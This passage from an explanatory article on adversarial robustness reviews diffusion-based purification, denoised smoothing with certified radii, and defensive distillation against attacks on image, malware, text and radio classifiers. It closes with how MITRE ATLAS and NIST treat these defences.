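Nie and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running an attack that uses no gradients. DiffPure kept 85.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, more than under AutoAttack, and they concluded that it was insensitive to gradient masking. The later results show that this check was too weak. An attack without gradients must compare the system's outputs for slightly different images, and random noise in the purifier makes those comparisons unreliable.

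Randomness also explains much of the remaining robustness. When Nie and colleagues used the same diffusion model but removed the noise deterministically, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests diffusion purifiers against an attacker who also knows the random choices. It concludes that they resist attacks mainly through randomness and have little ability to remove the adversarial changes.

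### One purification or several?

DiffPure turns the same input into a slightly different image each time, so an adversarial example may fail once and succeed on the next try. A test that purifies each image only once therefore gives a noisy estimate of robustness, and researchers disagree about what to do instead.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) counts an attack as successful if any one of several purifications leads to a wrong answer. By this standard, DiffPure-style defences kept less than 17.19% accuracy. The standard is strict because a system that classifies an image correctly 90% of the time gets ten independent tries all right only 35% of the time. It is reasonable when an attacker can resubmit the same image, as with a spam filter, but not when they have a single chance.

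Du and colleagues instead average the classifier's output over 50 purifications. An earlier attack, *DiffAttack* (2023), had reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When they applied averaging to adversarial images from that attack, accuracy was 61.57%. Some of the original attacks had therefore succeeded only because of the random noise drawn in that run, so randomness in a defence can make an attack look stronger than it is, as well as weaker.

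A defender can also purify each image several times and take a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. Kassis and colleagues found that voting helped somewhat against attacks with a fixed limit on each change. They then designed an attack whose changes vary smoothly between neighbouring pixels, which makes them harder for the purifier to remove. This attack reduced accuracy to about 0% even with voting. It uses a perceptual measure to limit how different the image looks, so the result isn't directly comparable with those for the 8/255 limit.

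### Purifiers from 2026

Newer purifiers are designed to use more information about the image. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that hides some patches of an image and rebuilds them from the visible ones. Small adversarial changes make the network rely on the wrong patches and rebuild the image badly. The defence adjusts the input to undo this disturbance before classification. Dou and colleagues report the best results so far on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also prove that disturbing the network's attention to the patches raises a lower bound on its rebuilding error, but the proof doesn't show that every adversarial example causes such a disturbance.

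*TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both fell to 0.0% under the smooth attack from Kassis and colleagues, while its own purifier stayed substantially more robust. It also tests its purifier on adversarial examples transferred from the DiffPure version. *NADD* (2026) describes another diffusion purifier and tests it with PGD and averaging, as Lee and Kim advise. These are better tests than DiffPure first received, but the designers ran them on their own defences, and outside researchers have repeatedly found stronger attacks on purifiers.

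Adaptive attacks are still hard to run well. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) covers purifiers for AI agents that work with web pages. Running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, so the original attack had stopped too early. In a separate check on ten pages, two purifiers kept 30% and 35% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 128/255, enough to turn any page a uniform grey. Either the agent could guess correctly about a third of the time, or the attack was still missing changes that would have worked.

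### Denoised smoothing

Denoised smoothing also adds noise and removes it, but it comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. It builds on randomized smoothing, which makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and outputs the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed randomized smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

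Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser $D$ in front of it:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left[ f(D(x + \eta)) = c \right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\eta$ is the random noise and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to restore the original pixels and others to preserve the classifier's original answer. The second kind of training normally needs the classifier's gradients, so for classifiers whose internals they could not access, they used other networks as substitutes. They applied the method to commercial image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose customers could not have used defensive distillation.

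In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the specially trained denoiser with a public diffusion model. They ran only one denoising step on each noisy copy, which gave a blurry but mostly faithful image. Running all the usual steps gave sharper images, but the model sometimes added details that changed the class.

### The certified radius

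Suppose the classifier and denoiser together choose class A for at least a fraction $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and any other class for at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change if the $L_2$ size of the attacker's change is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2} \left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B) \right)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

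Suppose that $\sigma = 0.5$ and that 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph get the answer "cat". The true fraction could be slightly lower than 91%, but with 99.9% confidence it is at least about 90%. No other class can then have more than 10%, and

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$$

Every change with an $L_2$ size below 0.64 leaves "cat" as the most likely answer. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, is about 3/255 per colour value. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 0.4/255, because the change is spread over many more values.

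The proof considers where the noisy copies lie. They form a cloud around the original image, and an attacker who changes the image moves the centre of the cloud. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the fraction of copies classified as "cat" can't fall far. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, in which a flat boundary lies at right angles to the attacker's move. For a change $\delta$, the fraction is still at least

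$$\Phi\left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} \right)$$

In the example, a change of size 0.4 could reduce the share of "cat" from 90% to 68%, and reducing it to 50% would take a change of at least 0.64.

This calculation depends on how often the system chooses each class and requires no assumptions about how the network works or how the attacker searches, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also covers attacks on the denoiser, because the vote counts the answers of the whole system, including the denoiser. The denoiser has to remove the random noise but not the attacker's change.

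A masked gradient provides no such guarantee. Multiplying a classifier's logits by 100 can mask its gradients, but it does not change the predicted classes or the votes, so the certified radius stays the same.

The guarantee applies only to the $L_2$ measure and to the vote, so classifying a single noisy copy isn't protected in the same way. There is also a small chance that the sample of noisy copies was misleading. A certified prediction can still be wrong.

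### Certified accuracy

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. This is the percentage of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The middle column shows the best earlier result that Carlini and colleagues list for classifiers trained specially for smoothing.

| $L_2$ radius | Salman and colleagues | Best specially trained classifier | Carlini and colleagues |
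|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.0 | 57.0 | 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 14.0 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 39.8 | 38.1 |
| 2.0 | – | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| 3.0 | – | 23.4 | 13.1 |

Without a denoiser, Salman and colleagues could certify only 4% of images at a radius of 0.5. With a public diffusion model as the denoiser, an unmodified classifier had higher certified accuracy than specially trained classifiers at small radii, but not at large ones. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image.

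Larger radii require stronger noise. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius above about 0.8 at 99.9% confidence. But stronger noise lowers accuracy. The ImageNet classifier was 88.6% accurate by itself, 82.8% with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 60.0% with $\sigma = 1$.

Carlini and colleagues reached 63.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 without retraining any model, partly because their classifier had been pretrained on a much larger image collection. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%, below the 60.4% of the best earlier method without extra data. Fine-tuning that classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%.

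Later work has also adapted the classifier. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to find denoised images with invented content and leaves them out of the fine-tuning. It reports higher certified accuracy than other denoised smoothing methods.

### What purifiers cost

Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time tasks. On one V100 graphics processor, they measured 0.055 seconds to classify a CIFAR-10 image without purification and 10.56 seconds with it, about 190 times as long. On ImageNet, the time rose from 0.062 to 17.14 seconds.

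Denoised smoothing needs only one denoising step per noisy copy of an image, but it needs many copies. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second on an A100, a faster processor, so the 100,000 copies they used to certify one image would take about two minutes. Predicting a class without computing its certified radius takes far fewer copies. Adversarial training adds no step when the network is in use.

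The computation DiffPure requires also protects it to some extent, though less than it might seem. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion purifier with only nine steps, which took two days on two A100s. Of 64 images classified correctly before the attack, 14.1% were still classified correctly afterward. The attack took about 1.5 GPU-hours per image, which is a burden for researchers who want to test thousands of images but not for an attacker who needs only one.

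The loss of accuracy on ordinary images depends on how many purifications the system uses. In tests by Du and colleagues, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.10% without purification. With DiffPure, it was 89.00% for one purification and 93.33% for the average of 50. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy more. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured an average accuracy of 87.72% for 66 publicly available defended CIFAR-10 models and 94.02% for 12 undefended ones, although the two groups also differ in architecture.

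A purifier also needs suitable training images, even when the classifier's own training data isn't available. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food, accuracy under attack was 7.65%, compared with 35.48% for the same kind of model trained on CIFAR-10. A model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did about as well as the CIFAR-10 model, at 37.89%.

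### Purifiers and adversarial training compared

The fairest comparison uses the same classifier architecture and limit on the attacker. This table compares DiffPure, under exact-gradient attacks, with the best networks adversarially trained without extra data that Nie and colleagues list from RobustBench. Those networks date from 2021 or earlier.

| Dataset and limit | Architecture | DiffPure (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
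|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 41.76 | 63.44 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 77.65 | 78.80 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 22 | 34.96 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 34 | 38.14 |

Adversarial training is clearly ahead in the first and third rows. The last row is less certain because a result from 100 images has a margin of error of about nine points. Under the $L_2$ limit the two methods are nearly equal, but DiffPure's figure is an average over 50 purifications, and a single purification gave 70.00%. Adversarial training has also improved since 2021. The 2023 model with 70.69% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is almost 29 points ahead of DiffPure, and it isn't the best on the leaderboard.

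Certified accuracy isn't directly comparable with the figures for adversarial training, because it is a lower limit on robust accuracy, while those figures are upper limits that a better attack could reduce. Carlini and colleagues certified up to 65.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, after fine-tuning a classifier trained on extra data. The system's true robust accuracy could be considerably higher. Its guarantee is of little use against the standard $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, because changing every colour value by that amount produces an $L_2$ distance of 1.74, and certified accuracy had already dropped to 35.5% at a radius of 1.

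Purifiers may still have an advantage against kinds of attack the developer didn't anticipate. In tests that Nie and colleagues cite, a network trained on $L_\infty$ changes had 49.0% accuracy against those changes, 19.2% against $L_2$ changes and 4.8% against an attack that slightly bends the image. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%, but its tests used the same adjoint gradients that led to overestimates of its robustness elsewhere. Nie and colleagues also report that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier made the classifier more robust, but they measured this with adjoint gradients too.

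## Use in other fields and in security guidance

Researchers have also tried defensive distillation on malware, text, radio signals and reinforcement learning. The best-documented of these tests, on malware and text, gave weaker results than the original tests on images. Official guidance is divided over whether to recommend it.

### Malware

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify Android apps as malicious or benign. They used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. For each app, the network receives 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests camera access.

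An attacker can't alter an app as freely as an image, because each feature is either present or absent and the app still has to work. Grosse and colleagues therefore adapted JSMA so that it only adds features, and only ones that need an extra line in the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. At each step, the attack computes how much each possible addition would raise the probability of "benign" and makes the one that would raise it most. It stops when the network classifies the app as benign, or after 20 additions.

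Against undistilled networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, the attack succeeded on 63% to 69% of the malware. Distillation lowered this to around 40%, and to 38.5% in the best case. It also reduced the networks' accuracy from 96–98% to 93–95% and sharply raised the share of unaltered malware that they missed. The 38.5% covers only malware that the network detected before the attack, so it excludes those misses.

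Nobody had adapted the attack to distillation, so even this modest gain may overstate the protection. With only two classes, all the derivatives the attack compares share a factor, the product of the two class probabilities. Shrinking this factor doesn't change which addition ranks highest. Flat gradients can stop this attack only if they round to zero, because the attack ends when no addition has a positive derivative. An attacker could avoid this by using the logits instead of the probabilities. Grosse and colleagues don't report how often the attack ended for this reason, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from gradient masking.

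In this study, distillation worked better than retraining on adversarial examples, which in one case lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%. But the retraining consisted of one more pass with 20 to 250 altered apps, which is very light compared with standard adversarial training.

### Text

In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) trained small convolutional networks to sort news articles into four categories and film reviews into good and bad. Their attack, based on one by Samanta and Mehta, goes through the words of a text, starting with the one that has the largest gradient. If a word is an adverb, the attack deletes it. Otherwise it replaces the word or inserts another in front of it, choosing from synonyms, common typing errors and words that occur in only one class of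 the training texts. In one case, inserting "Yukos", the name of a Russian oil company, into a report on an Olympic basketball match changed the network's classification from Sports to World.

The ranges in the table cover distillation temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40. For the last row, Soll and colleagues made adversarial examples on an undistilled network and tested them on another that was either distilled or simply retrained.

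| | News, undistilled | News, distilled | Reviews, undistilled | Reviews, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary texts (%) | 75.9 | 72.8–74.4 | 88.5 | 78.0–82.5 |
| Direct attack succeeds (%) | 98.2 | 97.2–98.1 | 98.4 | 96.1–97.4 |
| Median number of changes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Transferred examples succeed (%) | 36.9 | 32.3–33.7 | 25.0 | 19.9–25.3 |

Distillation lowered accuracy on the reviews by up to 10.5 points and had almost no benefit. The training differed slightly from the 2016 method because the hard labels had 10% of the weight in the loss. Some of the altered texts read oddly, for both the distilled and undistilled networks. In one review, the attack replaced "different" with "trivia", which a person would notice.

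Nobody had adapted this attack to distillation either, which makes the negative result stronger. Soll and colleagues suggest that gradient masking has little effect here because the attack uses gradients only to rank the words by importance. Even if all the gradients rounded to zero, the attack could still try the words one by one, unranked.

Raina and colleagues weakened text attacks by enlarging a classifier's logits, but those attacks were of a different kind because they relied on the model's probabilities.

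### Radio signals, intrusion detection and reinforcement learning

More recent work often alters defensive distillation or combines it with other methods, which makes it hard to tell what distillation contributes. For example, *Attention-Enhanced Defensive Distillation Network for Channel Estimation in V2X mm-Wave Secure Communication* (Qi, Liu and Ye, 2024) applies a modified version to channel estimation, which means working out how the surroundings change a radio signal on its way to the receiver. The distilled network is smaller than its teacher and learns partly from hard labels, and the teacher trains on adversarial examples as well as ordinary data.

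They tested it with the fast gradient sign method, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The strongest version of the fast gradient sign method succeeded 7.7% of the time against their network and 9.6% against a convolutional network. That small gap can't be credited to distillation, because the two networks have different architectures and the convolutional one appears to come from an earlier distillation defence for the same data. The tests also used only standard attacks, none designed for this system.

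*Navigating the Dual-Use Nature and Security Implications of Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces* (2025), a survey of panels that steer radio waves, describes a distillation defence against gradient-based attacks on the neural networks that control these panels. It also lists gradient masking as a defence. The survey proposes combining distillation with input transformation and attack detection, but notes that attackers who fail will change their perturbations to get past a detector.

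In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another survey, describes a distillation loss for such agents that needs no adversarial examples. Part of this loss penalises the Jacobian directly, an approach that Papernot and colleagues had rejected for image classifiers as too demanding. The survey concludes that distillation isn't enough by itself, because it happens before deployment and so the agent adapts poorly to attacks that change while it is running. Small errors in the agent's estimates of future reward can also build up over many decisions.

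For network intrusion detection, *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* (Awad, Zakaria and Hassan, 2025) combines adversarial training, random noise in the training data, a denoising network in front of the classifier, and label smoothing, a simple way to soften labels without a teacher network. It does not include defensive distillation.

### MITRE's catalogue

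MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and measures against them. The catalogue's entry on model hardening used to recommend "adversarial training or network distillation". That wording still appears in copies of the catalogue, including the website PromptRiskDB and *mitre atlas course of action* from CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg.

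MITRE revised the entry on 31 July 2026. The entry is now titled "Predictive AI Model Hardening" and lists adversarial training, robust model architectures, defensive distillation and certified robustness methods. The new wording is clearer, because "network distillation" could also mean ordinary distillation, which was never designed as a defence. The entry also lists robust architectures separately from distillation, which is consistent with the 2016 method, since that method leaves the architecture unchanged. However, the entry doesn't rank the techniques, cite any research or mention the attacks that defeated distillation.

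MITRE lists cleaning the input as a separate measure called input restoration, which includes denoising, compression, feature squeezing and randomised transformations. It tells developers to test input restoration against adaptive attackers who account for the preprocessing. The hardening entry has no such advice, although distillation needs the same kind of test. MITRE assigns both hardening and input restoration to the stages in which developers prepare data and build the model, and it also assigns input restoration to later stages, including deployment. Another entry covers detecting and blocking adversarial inputs.

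### NIST's taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a less favourable view. In the discussion of altered inputs in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, NIST (2025) mentions defensive distillation only as a defence that Carlini and Wagner's attack has beaten. It warns that researchers have a history of publishing defences that pass weak tests and then fail against stronger attacks, and it calls for evaluations to use strong adaptive attacks.

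According to NIST, three classes of defence have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that no allowed change to an input can alter the network's prediction, but it requires a lot of computation and scales poorly to large networks. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing usually lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, so NIST regards designing models that are both robust and accurate as an open problem.

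NIST's list of resilient defences includes an input-level step in certified form. Under randomized smoothing, it lists the combination of a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier that Carlini and colleagues used. The list omits uncertified filters, and NIST cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a defence against them.

### Why people still recommend it

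Some recommendations seem to confuse defensive distillation with ordinary distillation. The 2026 review *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* calls defensive distillation "a powerful tool" for uses such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, but describes the distilled model as imitating a more complex one, which is how ordinary distillation works. Qi and colleagues likewise credit Hinton and colleagues with introducing the defence.

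Saving computation is a more substantial reason to use distillation. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that adversarial training requires a lot of computation and depends on the kinds of attack used to generate the examples. Distillation on clean images avoids both problems, and it was much faster in the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues. But faster training is of little use if the network is almost as easy to fool afterwards.

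Researchers may also assume that attackers know less than the strongest tests allow. Awad and colleagues call an attacker with full knowledge of the model and its data "an unrealistic assumption". This may be true of many systems, but defensive distillation has also failed against attackers who can't see the weights. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

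Limiting the number of queries, which MITRE lists as a separate measure, would slow some of these attackers. MITRE acknowledges that a limit may not stop attacks that need few queries or run against an offline model.

Real attackers may also be less skilled than researchers. NIST cites a study of a commercial system that detects phishing pages from their appearance. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them with simple methods, such as cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. There is no obvious reason distillation would help against these methods, because they don't follow gradients.

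Defensive distillation is most likely to stop an attacker who has the network's weights and can compute its gradients, but runs an older attack without adapting it. Such an attacker is less plausible now than in 2016, because Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on distilled networks without modification, has become a standard test. Qi and colleagues and Awad and colleagues both include it in their tests.
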